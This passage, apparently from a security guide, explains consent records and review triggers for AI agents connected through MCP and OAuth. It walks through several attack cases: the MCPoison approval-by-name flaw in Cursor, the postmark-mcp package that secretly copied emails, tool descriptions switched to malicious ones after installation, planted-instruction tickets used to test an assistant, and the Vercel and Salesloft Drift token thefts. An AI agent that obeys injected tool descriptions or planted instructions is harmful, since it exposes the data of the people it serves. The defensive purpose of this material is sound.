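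VERA determines which agents should lose authority but relies on another system to notify them, so a remote agent may keep working until the notice arrives. An agent that rightly keeps its authority may also still have jobs from an assistant that has lost its own. Zhu and Wang therefore require a new authorization decision before any remaining job moves to another root. If the support assistant loses authority, for example, the translation agent can't finish that assistant's jobs merely because the billing assistant still uses it.

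Few companies can run either system yet, but most can list in the record the agents the client may pass work to and who operates each one, so that the person revoking access knows whom to call. The support assistant doesn't need other agents to draft a reply, so its entry can be "Other agents: none", provided the vendor can switch delegation off.

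## Events that should reopen the review

The support assistant's approval lasts until 30 November, but the client, server or set of tools that the approver agreed to can change much sooner. An approval holds only while the facts it was based on stay the same. Each field in the consent record therefore has a corresponding review trigger, an event that reopens the decision early.

Many companies have no such triggers. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) notes under "Poor approval workflows" that even where users must approve a connection, a later change to what a trusted server can do or reach "often can be made without approval". A harmless service could later start to access sensitive data without anyone reviewing the change.

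*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry, where developers list servers for others to use. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address, and 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a move from a takeover, and MCP doesn't notify existing clients of the change.

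### A trigger for each fact

For the support assistant, the list could look like this:

| Fact in the record | Event that reopens the review | How the company finds out | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client ID and redirect addresses | The vendor edits the client's file or switches to another ID | A daily script compares the file with the saved copy | Security team |
| Server operator | Another company takes over the ticket service | Contract notice, or a new name on the invoice | Head of customer support |
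| Server address and issuer | Either differs from the record | The host program compares them before each sign-in | Security team |
| Server version | The operator releases a new one | Release notes, or the installed package for a local server | Head of customer support |
| Tool definitions | The hash changes | The host program fetches the list and recomputes the hash | Head of customer support and security team |
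| Scopes | The server asks for a new scope, or an old one allows more | Refused requests, and a monthly test with a limited account | Head of customer support |
| Data reached | The assistant's account gains another queue | The ticket system's permission log | Whoever is responsible for that queue |
| Model | The vendor replaces it | Contract notice, and a fixed set of test tickets | Head of customer support |
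| Accountable owner | The head of customer support leaves or changes jobs | The personnel system's list of leavers | The owner's manager |
| Vendor's security | The vendor has a breach or a serious flaw | Vendor notices and public advisories | Security team |
| Pattern of use | The assistant makes far more calls, or calls a tool it has never used | Alerts on the ticket server's logs | Security team |

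Software can detect about half of these events. The company learns of the rest only if someone tells it, so the vendor's contract should include a duty to give notice.

A new model is especially easy to miss because the assistant's token doesn't show which model chose an action. If the approver tested the assistant in August with ten tickets that contained planted instructions, and it ignored the instructions in all ten, that result is weak evidence of how a replacement model would behave. The company can rerun the same tickets after a model change, and once a month in case the vendor forgets to announce one. Differences in a draft's wording are normal, but the review should be reopened if a draft follows a planted instruction.

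Alerts on unusual use need a baseline. If the assistant normally makes 10 calls a minute, an alert at 30 would detect a bulk copy of the tickets but also go off on a busy Monday. A thief who copies one extra ticket a minute would stay below it. The number of tickets the assistant reads per draft it writes is a better measure, since it shouldn't rise with the number of customers. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, which would provide the data to calculate this ratio.

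A change in what the assistant is used for should also reopen the review, but no log shows this clearly. If the sales team starts using the assistant to look for customers who might buy more, its calls may look much like the ones it makes for support work. The owner has to ask staff what they use it for.

### Detecting changed tool definitions

MCP has a notification for changes to a server's tool list, but it is a weak trigger for reopening the review. GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint* quotes the specification, which says only that servers that declare support for the notification "SHOULD" send it. *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) explains that, under the current revision, a client must also subscribe to receive it. The client may then ignore it. In *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a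 user reported that Cursor didn't pick up a new tool until the session restarted. An attacker who controls the server also has no reason to announce the change.

The program that hosts the agent should therefore fetch the tool list itself and compare it with the record. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) specifies that tool lists no longer vary between connections in the current revision, so a difference more likely means that somebody changed the tools. The program can check again whenever the cached list expires.

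One hash for the whole list shows only that something changed. A separate hash for each tool shows what:

```python
# old and new map each tool's name to the hash of its definition
added   = new.keys() - old.keys()
removed = old.keys() - new.keys()
changed = {t for t in old.keys() & new.keys() if old[t] != new[t]}
```

Suppose in October the ticket service adds `merge_accounts` and rewrites the description of `draft_reply`. The program can hide the new tool and block the changed one while `get_ticket` continues to work. It has to do this before the model reads the tool list, because a malicious description can influence the model even if it never calls that tool.

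The NSA cites a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also had access to WhatsApp messages. The server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use, so a check at installation would have passed it.

The company has to keep its own copy of the definitions, because the public registry doesn't store them. Kraishan found no tool definitions in the registry's 72,606 version records. *ETDI* (2025), a proposed extension to MCP, would have providers sign each definition and issue a new version for every change. If a definition changed under the same version number, the client would ask the user to approve it again. The signature would prove who made the change, but a provider who turned malicious could still sign a malicious definition.

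Reopening the review whenever a tool definition changes would mean frequent reviews. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Many of the changes only reworded a description, but even harmless changes can affect an agent's work. When the researchers altered servers to imitate real updates, GPT-5.4's task-completion score fell by 13.7%. The owner therefore has a practical reason to look at a changed tool, even if the security team is satisfied.

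### MCPoison: an approval tied to a name

Cursor reads a project's MCP servers from a file in the project folder. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server, and the command's arguments. Cursor used to ask the developer to approve an entry the first time it appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, a report for the security company Check Point, showed that Cursor then tied the approval to the name alone. They called the flaw MCPoison, and it worked like this:

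1. An attacker adds an entry to a shared project with a harmless command, such as one that prints a line of text.
2. A colleague opens the project, sees the prompt and approves the entry.
3. The attacker keeps the name but replaces the command with one that gives the attacker control of the colleague's computer.
4. Cursor runs the new command without asking, and runs it again each time the colleague opens the project.

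The attacker needed permission to edit the shared project, or some way to write files on the victim's machine, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54136*. That rules out a stranger but not a contractor or someone who has stolen a colleague's password. Check Point told Cursor about the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up the prompt again.

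A trigger for changes to the server's address would have caught MCPoison. For a local server, the address is the exact command that starts it, so Cursor would have had to compare that command with the approved one before running it. Checking a hash of the tool definitions would have come too late, because Cursor has to start a server before it can request its tool definitions, and starting the server ran the attacker's command. The triggers for scopes and the client ID wouldn't have fired, since the attack didn't need a token.

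An attacker could rewrite `server.py` without changing the command `python tools/server.py`. Comparing commands would miss the change, so the program's hash must also be checked against the recorded one each time the server starts.

### postmark-mcp: an update to a trusted package

In 2025, a developer published a package called `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. It let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. According to Koi, the security company that exposed it, 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The agents couldn't detect it because the tool still reported each message as sent.

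ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025 and reports more than 1,643 downloads of the package. Koi's estimate that the attack affected about 300 organizations is based on a guess that a fifth of weekly downloads were in active use.

| Check | Would it have caught the change? |
|---|---|
| Package version | Yes, if the company had fixed the version at 1.0.15 and someone had read the new code before updating |
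| Hash of tool definitions | Probably not, because the new line was in the code behind the tool |
| Server command, scopes and owner | No, because none of them had to change |
| Filter on outgoing connections | Probably not, because Postmark itself would have delivered the copies |
| Email logs | Yes, but only after the first copies had left |
| Public advisory | Yes, nine days after the release |

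The version trigger is the only one that could have prevented the theft, but a reviewer who read only the release notes would probably have approved the update. Comparing the two versions' code would have revealed one new line containing an unfamiliar email address. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* lists unpinned versions as a common mistake, because agents then pick up releases that nobody has reviewed.

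OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, identified version 1.0.16 as malicious on 26 September. A company with a list of its MCP servers and their versions could have matched the entry automatically, which would have limited the damage. The NSA recommends keeping such a list and subscribing to security feeds.

The publisher named in an otherwise careful record would have been wrong from the start. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm. An approver who asked Postmark to confirm the publisher would have refused version 1.0.0. Triggers can't catch this error, because they detect changes and the publisher hadn't changed.

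The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked about it, but copies already on people's machines kept running. A package's disappearance should therefore also reopen the review. AWS describes a stronger response. Developers' tools fetch a company's list of approved servers at startup and typically every 24 hours, and if someone removes a server from the list, the tools shut down the local copy.

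### When the interface stays the same

A company can pin the version of a local package and read its code, but it can do neither with a remote server. The server's operator can rewrite the code behind a tool without making any entry in the consent record inaccurate.

A tool's behaviour can change even when its server's version is fixed. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently, although the researchers had fixed every server's version. Three were weather tools with new content. Another three relied on a library whose version wasn't fixed, and after a reinstallation the library's new version worded its error messages differently. The researchers found no sign of malice in any of the seven.

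Their proposed defence is to record how a tool behaves. At approval, software sends the tool a set of test requests and stores the responses. Later it repeats a random selection, ignores details that always vary, such as timestamps, and compares the rest. If a change affects a share `p` of possible requests, the chance that at least one of `m` random tests reveals it is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^m
```

If a change affects 5% of requests, 32 tests would find it about 81% of the time and 100 tests about 99%. The tests might all miss a change that affects only tickets containing the word "passport". The selection of tests also has to stay secret, since a server that recognized them could answer them correctly and mishandle other requests.

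Chen and colleagues tried this with an agent whose tools they had secretly altered. The agent received wrong data in 15 of 16 tasks without the tests and in 9 with them. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the altered behaviour. A full check took up to 512 calls per tool, and it is only safe on tools that don't change anything or in a separate test system.

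This method wouldn't have caught `postmark-mcp`, because the hidden copy didn't alter the tool's response. To find such side effects, someone has to check what the tool does besides return a response. For the ticket server, the company could open a ticket from a mailbox it controls, call `draft_reply` on it and see whether an email arrives. An email would show that the tool had started sending replies, but the test wouldn't detect copies sent to someone else.

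Approving a remote server therefore always means partly trusting its operator. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers* (2025), from a non-profit security group, combines approval with other controls, including least-privilege access and isolation of the client. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* summarizes the guide's principles as understanding what a server is allowed to do, restricting and validating its behaviour, and monitoring it continuously while it runs. The support assistant already has the restriction that helps most, because the ticket server enforces its scopes even if the assistant's vendor changes everything else. The ticket server's operator is under no comparable limit and already holds the tickets.

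### Suspend, hold or continue

When a trigger fires, the company can respond in several ways:

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the connection at once | Signs of an attack, or an agent that can do serious harm | A false alarm stops useful work |
| Keep the approved version running | The company controls which version runs | The old version may contain a flaw that the new one fixes |
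| Continue and notify the owner | Small changes that are easy to reverse | Harm can occur before anyone reads the notice |

API7's *Review and Approve MCP Servers* describes how AISIX, a gateway between agents and MCP servers, handles a team's proposal to change the web address of a server already in use. The gateway stores the proposal separately, and agents keep using the approved address during the review. If a reviewer approves the proposal, the gateway applies it in one step. If the reviewer rejects it, nothing changes for the agents.

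API7 also distinguishes edits that count as a new review from those that don't:

| Counts as a new review | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Server name, web address and connection method | Timeout |
| Credentials and scopes | Switching the server on or off |
| Environments that can use the server | |
| The API description from which the gateway generates tools | |

This is a good model for a consent record, because the edits in the first column can change where data goes or what an agent can do. But anyone with permission to approve servers can edit a live one directly, and the change takes effect without a second person's approval. Revoking a server that has a proposal waiting also takes two steps, because the first rejection only discards the proposal. Someone revoking access in an emergency who doesn't know this may stop after the first step and leave the server running.

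Slack's rule is narrower. An administrator who approves an app sees its MCP servers and can allow or deny each one. Under Slack's *Admin approval for apps with MCP servers*, the app needs approval again if it adds a server from a different domain, and users don't see the new server until the app is reapproved. Kraishan similarly recommends requiring fresh consent for a move to a new host. A new domain is easy to detect and rarely a false alarm. But Slack's stated rule wouldn't cover the billing server in the earlier example, which is on the same domain as the ticket server.

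Security fixes need a faster review than new features, because keeping the old version during the review can be risky. A company that stayed on Cursor 1.2.4 while it reviewed version 1.3 would have kept the MCPoison flaw until the review ended.

The company usually can't keep the old version of a tool on a remote server. The AISIX gateway can hold back changes to its own settings, but if the ticket service rewrites a tool at the same address, those settings don't change and there is nothing to hold back. The company can still block the changed tool and let the others run, which is often enough. If `draft_reply` changed, the assistant loses its main function for a few days, and staff write the replies themselves.

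### Too many triggers or too few

US government agencies have dealt with this trade-off for years because they must formally authorize their information systems. *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2018, sets out the process. It describes ongoing authorization as "time-driven or event-driven", in a definition that Rise8, a software company, reproduces. A time-driven review happens at an agreed interval, even if nothing seems to have changed. An event-driven review follows a particular change and can cover the whole system or only the affected part.

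If too many events trigger a review, people may stop reporting them. In 2009, NIST invited comments on a draft that defined which changes were significant enough to require reauthorization. Walter Houser commented in OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009) that many had come to consider no change significant, "largely to avoid reauthorization", and that agencies might delay valuable upgrades for the same reason. This is one person's observation, but an owner who has to justify the assistant again each time its vendor corrects a typo has the same incentive.

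*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports that, over 89 days in the public MCP registry, 11.9% of entries changed in some way within 30 days, but the description changed in only 3.3%. If a company's 200 connections changed at similar rates, reviewing after any change would mean about 24 reviews a month, while reviewing only after description changes would mean about 7. The real numbers could be quite different, since a registry description is a short summary, not the tool definitions.

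Rechecking only the servers that change most worked poorly when Bharti tested it. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes found only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. The busiest 5% did produce 61% of all changes, and Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding, although the scanner behind that figure was often wrong. Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever its hash changes and checking every server periodically, which combines both of NIST's approaches. Microsoft's *Define MCP Server and Tool Approval Policy* also combines them, with a regular review schedule and particular attention to servers that Microsoft or the company's own developers have changed.

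Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* explains that under NIST's approach, a review schedule can replace the end date. This would be risky for most agents, because NIST requires a robust monitoring programme for ongoing authorization, and a company that can't tell when its vendor changes the model doesn't have one. The 90-day limit should stay as the time-driven review for anything the triggers miss.

Sorting the triggers by urgency keeps the number of full reviews down. For the support assistant, three levels are enough:

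| Level | Events | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspend | The issuer or server address differs from the record; a redirect address moves to another domain; the vendor reports a breach; the assistant reads far more tickets than it answers | The security team suspends the connection within an hour and tells the owner |
| 2. Block and review | A tool is new or changed; a scope allows more; the account gains a queue; the vendor changes the model; the server has a new operator; the accountable owner leaves | The host program blocks the new part where it can, and the owner or their manager decides within five working days |
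| 3. Note for renewal | The version number changes but the tool definitions don't; the operator removes a tool; the client gets a new logo | The owner adds a line to the record and looks at it before 30 November |

The levels depend on what the agent can do. A new model is at level 2 here because an employee reads every reply before it goes out. For an agent that could pay refunds without approval, a new model would be at level 1. A new version number would move up to level 2 for a local package because, as with `postmark-mcp`, little besides that number may change.

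Software can assign most events to a level, but a person should be able to escalate one. For example, five changes at level 3 in one week might mean the operator is rebuilding the service, which deserves a closer look than any one change would.

Level 2 also needs a rule for unfinished reviews. If the five days pass without a decision, the host program should suspend the connection. Otherwise the assistant could keep working until 30 November even if someone opened a review in October and forgot about it.

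## A complete record tested against two breaches

With the review triggers added, the support assistant's consent record is complete. Each arrow points to whatever enforces the limit before it.

```
CONSENT RECORD: support assistant at the ticket service

PURPOSE     Draft replies to delivery and refund questions,
            for staff to check and send          → nobody
OWNER       Ana Duarte, head of customer support
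CLIENT      https://assistant.example/client.json
            Registration: metadata document
            Redirect: https://assistant.example/callback
            Publisher: Assistant Software Ltd
            Other agents: none                   → vendor setting
SERVER      Ticket service 4.2, run by Tickets Ltd
            Issuer: https://login.tickets.example

→ host program
            Tool definitions: sha256:9f2c…       → host program
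RESOURCE    https://mcp.tickets.example/support  → ticket server
            Data: "Refunds", "Deliveries" queues → account used
            New accounts, credentials, links: none

→ host program
SCOPES      tickets:read                         → ticket server
              Reads the customer's messages;
              tickets:list shows only subject lines
              Also opens export_tickets: blocked → host program
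            replies:draft                        → ticket server
              Saves a proposed answer;
              replies:send could send it unseen
              No other customer's details        → host program
            Refused: tickets:*                   → authorization server
GATES       Any message to a customer: a support employee
            on shift approves; unsent if nobody answers
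            within 8 working hours               → ticket server
EXPIRY      Earliest of:
            30 November 2026, end of day         → authorization server
            14 days in which nobody sends a draft → owner
            the team stops using the assistant   → owner
REVOCATION  Who: owner, security team, consenting employee
            Where: "Connected apps", login.tickets.example
            What: grant, refresh and access tokens
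            Longest delay: 60 minutes
            Then: cancel queued jobs; vendor deletes copies
            within 30 days
TRIGGERS    Suspend: wrong issuer or address, vendor breach,
            bulk reading of tickets
            Block and review: new or changed tool, wider
            scope or data, new model or operator, owner leaves
            Note: new version number alone, removed tool
APPROVED    Piet Hallam, head of business systems,
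            1 September 2026, before the first sign-in
```

Hallam could see before signing that no software enforces the purpose.

Real breaches test such a record better than an invented company would. In both breaches below, attackers stole OAuth tokens from the maker of an AI product and used them to access the data of people who had connected that product.

### Vercel, April 2026

Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had read some customers' environment variables. These settings, which an application loads when it runs, often include passwords and keys for other services. The attack began at Context.ai, whose AI Office Suite offered agents that built presentations, documents and spreadsheets and could act in a user's other applications.

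Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from both companies' statements and press reports:

1. In about February, malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole passwords and tokens.
2. In March, the attacker entered Context.ai's systems at Amazon's cloud service and took OAuth tokens that belonged to users of the Office Suite.
3. One token came from a Vercel employee. With it, the attacker got into the employee's Google Workspace account, which holds a company's email, files and calendars.
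4. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and began listing customers' environment variables.

Vercel (2026) adds that the attacker took the last step through the employee's own Vercel account and decrypted variables that customers hadn't marked as sensitive.

The two companies emphasize different failures. Vercel traces the incident to the compromise of Context.ai, which it calls a third-party tool that one employee used, and doesn't discuss what permissions that employee had granted. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that Vercel was not a customer, but that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a company account and granted "Allow All" permissions. It adds that Vercel's own OAuth settings appear to have allowed this grant to give broad access to the company's Workspace. Both accounts can be true, but neither lists the scopes behind "Allow All" or explains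 how a stolen token led to control of an account, so it's hard to say how much the broad permissions contributed.

Context.ai had noticed the break-in in March. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the Office Suite. Context.ai says it learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken users' tokens as well. On 19 April Vercel published the client ID of Context.ai's app so other companies could search for it, and warned that the compromise might affect hundreds of users across many organizations. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

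### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Drift held the tokens for these connections.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, dated the thefts for Google. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reported how the attackers got in, and Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company, published its own timeline as a victim. Together they give this sequence:

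| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Attackers explore Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code. They later enter Drift's cloud systems and take customers' tokens. |
| 8 August | The attackers start using the tokens to copy data from Salesforce customers. |
| 9 August | Stolen tokens for Drift's email connection open a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. |
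| 17 August | The attackers export Cloudflare's support cases. |
| 18 August | Last known theft from a Salesforce customer |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all Drift tokens for Salesforce. |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare. |
| 28 August | Google widens its warning from Salesforce to every service connected to Drift. |

A Google analyst said more than 700 organizations were potentially affected, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers".

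Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. The attackers logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August, spent days working out what was there, and then copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. They wanted passwords and keys that would open other systems. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put these in support cases, but some had, and it found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any.

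### What each field would have changed

The verdicts below are judgements, not findings, about what would have happened if somebody at Vercel had written a record for the Office Suite, each Drift customer had written one for its Salesforce connection, and software had enforced the limits it could.

| Field | Vercel | Drift customers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Some help, because making slides doesn't explain "Allow All" | Some help, because website chat doesn't obviously require old support cases |
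| Accountable owner | Little | Could have ended forgotten connections |
| Client | Nothing for Vercel, but faster searches elsewhere | Faster search |
| Server | Nothing | A list of every service connected to Drift |
| Resource | Nothing, because the token worked where it was meant to | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Scopes | Probably less access | Probably less data lost |
| Human gates | Nothing, unless Google enforced them | Nothing, unless Salesforce enforced them |
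| Expiry | Depends on when the employee signed up | Probably nothing, except for former customers |
| Revocation | Little | Faster clean-up outside Salesforce |
| Review triggers | Nothing until April | Vendor's notice too late, but an alert on unusual use might have worked |
| Approver and date | Might have prevented the breach | Nothing, because companies had chosen Drift deliberately |

A required approval had the best chance of stopping the Vercel breach. Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests* describes a queue of apps that an administrator hasn't yet reviewed. The queue shows who asked for each app and which data the app has requested before, and the administrator can block the app or allow only specific scopes. If the Office Suite had gone through this queue, an administrator would have had to decide whether a consumer product belonged on a company account. They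 might still have approved it, and marking it as "Trusted" would have let it request all Google data, leaving the employee free to click "Allow All".

Narrower scopes would have left less to steal. Google says that some of its scopes open only the files a user selects, and that an administrator can permit these while restricting the rest of Google's file storage. A token limited this way would probably have exposed some documents but not the employee's email, which Trend Micro names as a possible source of further passwords. It is uncertain whether the Office Suite could have worked with such limited access, since its agents also acted in other applications.

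In Salesforce, a restricted account could also have limited the loss. Workato's *Salesforce*, a guide from a company that connects business software, says Workato's connector gets the same permissions as the Salesforce user who sets it up. If Drift had used an account that could create support cases but not read old ones, the export of 17 August would have produced very little. Cloudflare hasn't published what its Drift account could do or needed to do, and a chat agent that tells visitors the status of their existing requests has to read at least some cases. Cloudflare recommends that companies not give vendors administrator accounts.

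The recorded client ID helps after a breach. This is the one that Vercel published:

```
110671459871-30f1spbu0hptbs60cb4vsmv79i7bbvqj.apps.googleusercontent.com
```

The client ID doesn't contain Context.ai's name, and Vercel published the attack's origin about seven hours after it published the ID. A company that had recorded only "AI Office Suite" could not have matched the ID to its list. Administrators can also look up an app by its client ID in Google's administrator console and see how many people use it and which scopes it has requested, although new apps typically take one or two days to appear there. For a Google account, the record mainly adds the reason for the access and the name of someone to call.

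For Drift, the publisher's name would have been the better search term, because one vendor can have a different client ID at each service. On 28 August, customers needed a list of everything they had connected to Drift, and Larsen and colleagues directed them to Drift's own settings page. Salesloft later took Drift offline, CyberScoop reported, but a company that kept its own list would still have had it. Customers also needed the list for revocation, because Salesloft replaced the OAuth keys it managed centrally, but anyone who had connected Drift to another service with an API key had to revoke that key at the service.

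A 90-day expiry would probably not have mattered to most Drift customers. If approval dates were spread evenly, about one in nine approvals would have expired during the ten days of theft, and most owners would have renewed them because they were still using Drift. An expiry could have mattered to a company that had stopped using it. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes the security company as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, but the company still had a token to shut off when it learned of the breach. An expiry date could have ended that access, or an owner could have revoked it when the contract ended. SpyCloud doesn't say when it stopped being a customer, so a 90-day approval may still have been running.

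The same uncertainty applies to Vercel. The Office Suite came out in June 2025, and neither company says when the employee signed up. If the employee signed up before December and never renewed, a 90-day approval would have expired before March, and the attacker would have stolen a useless token. An employee who was still using the product would probably have renewed.

### Limits that don't bind a thief

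Human approval gates in Drift would have done little, because the attackers didn't need to run Drift's chat agent. CyberScoop reports that they used their own Python program to send the stolen tokens straight to Salesforce. This would not have triggered an approval prompt in Drift. Only a gate at Salesforce, such as requiring a second person to approve bulk exports, could have stopped them.

The support assistant's record has a weakness of this kind. Its gate on sending replies would still stop someone with a stolen token, but the block on `export_tickets` would not, because only the host program enforces it. The thief could call the export tool directly and download every ticket the assistant's account can open, much as the attackers did at Cloudflare. Hallam should ask the ticket service to withhold the tool from the assistant's account. If the service can't, the entry should read "blocked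 by the host program only; a stolen token can export".

### Finding out in time

A trigger for vendor breaches works only after someone tells the company about the breach. In March, Context.ai told one customer about its breach, but Vercel wasn't a customer. Cloudflare was notified on 23 August, six days after its data was stolen and three days after Salesloft revoked the tokens. Suspending Drift within an hour of the notice would have been sensible, but it wouldn't have prevented the theft of any support cases.

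The first warning can also come from a company other than the one breached. Trend Micro relays a Vercel customer's report that OpenAI warned the customer about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed its breach. The customer said the key had never existed outside Vercel. This is a single report and doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach by then, but a record that listed only "vendor notices" as a source would not have covered OpenAI's warning.

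An alert on unusual use doesn't depend on a notice. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) seems to overstate the difficulty when it argues that victims could not detect the Drift breach because all the activity went through an app they had already approved. The attackers' requests carried labels such as `Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0`, and Larsen and colleagues traced some of them to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. At Cloudflare, four and a half days passed between the first login and the export. An alert for any use of Drift's token from an unfamiliar address could have gone off on the first evening. Somebody would still have had to collect the logs, which Cloudflare admits can be difficult for traffic between two outside companies, and then act on the alert.

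### The case that the record would have made no difference

At Vercel, probably nobody would have written a consent record. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* argues that the attackers exploited "a definition gap" rather than a gap in procurement. An employee signed up for a consumer product on their own, so nothing prompted the company to treat its maker as a supplier. A rule requiring a record for every connection would have depended on that employee, the person least likely to think of it. A record alone would not have stopped the employee from connecting the app, but a setting that held back unreviewed apps would have, even without a record.

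Trend Micro recommends treating every authorized OAuth app as a vendor. The company could then have found the Office Suite by regularly comparing Google's console with its own records. It would have had up to nine months to find the employee this way, depending on when the employee signed up. However, the comparison starts from the console's list, which a company could review without keeping records.

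The Drift breach is a stronger case against the record because the approver wasn't careless. Companies had chosen the product, knew who published it and had a reason to connect it to Salesforce, so a careful approver would have signed. On 17 August, a typical record could have been accurate in every field while the attackers used a valid token, within its scopes, at the correct server and before the approval expired. The failure was at Salesloft, and no customer's record could have prevented it.

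Okta's case is close to a natural experiment, because it also used Drift and the attackers tried one of its stolen tokens. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that the attempt failed because its Salesforce system accepted Drift's token only from approved network addresses, a restriction that Okta calls the single most important control. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that its controls also protected it that autumn, when attackers stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight. Okta sells security products and so has an interest in this account, but the mechanism is simple and Okta's logs recorded the failed attempts. The record above doesn't mention the address restriction that protected Okta.

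The objection is right about what stopped the theft, but it leaves out how the restriction got there. Since late 2023, Okta has required the software suppliers it considers critical to meet a written list of controls, including support for limiting machine access by network address. Drift had published the addresses it used, and Salesforce could enforce such a limit. Other customers could have done the same, but somebody had to ask for the addresses and enter them. A consent record can prompt that question before the token exists, with one more line under the client:

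```
            Network addresses: 203.0.113.0/28    → ticket server
```

The entry suits the support assistant, which runs on its vendor's servers, if the vendor uses fixed addresses and the ticket service can check them. It wouldn't suit an agent on a laptop that moves between networks. For such agents, OAuth has an extension that ties a token to a key held by the client, so a thief can't use the token without the key. Both measures are weaker against an attacker inside the vendor's systems, and the attackers were inside Drift's cloud environment when they took the tokens.
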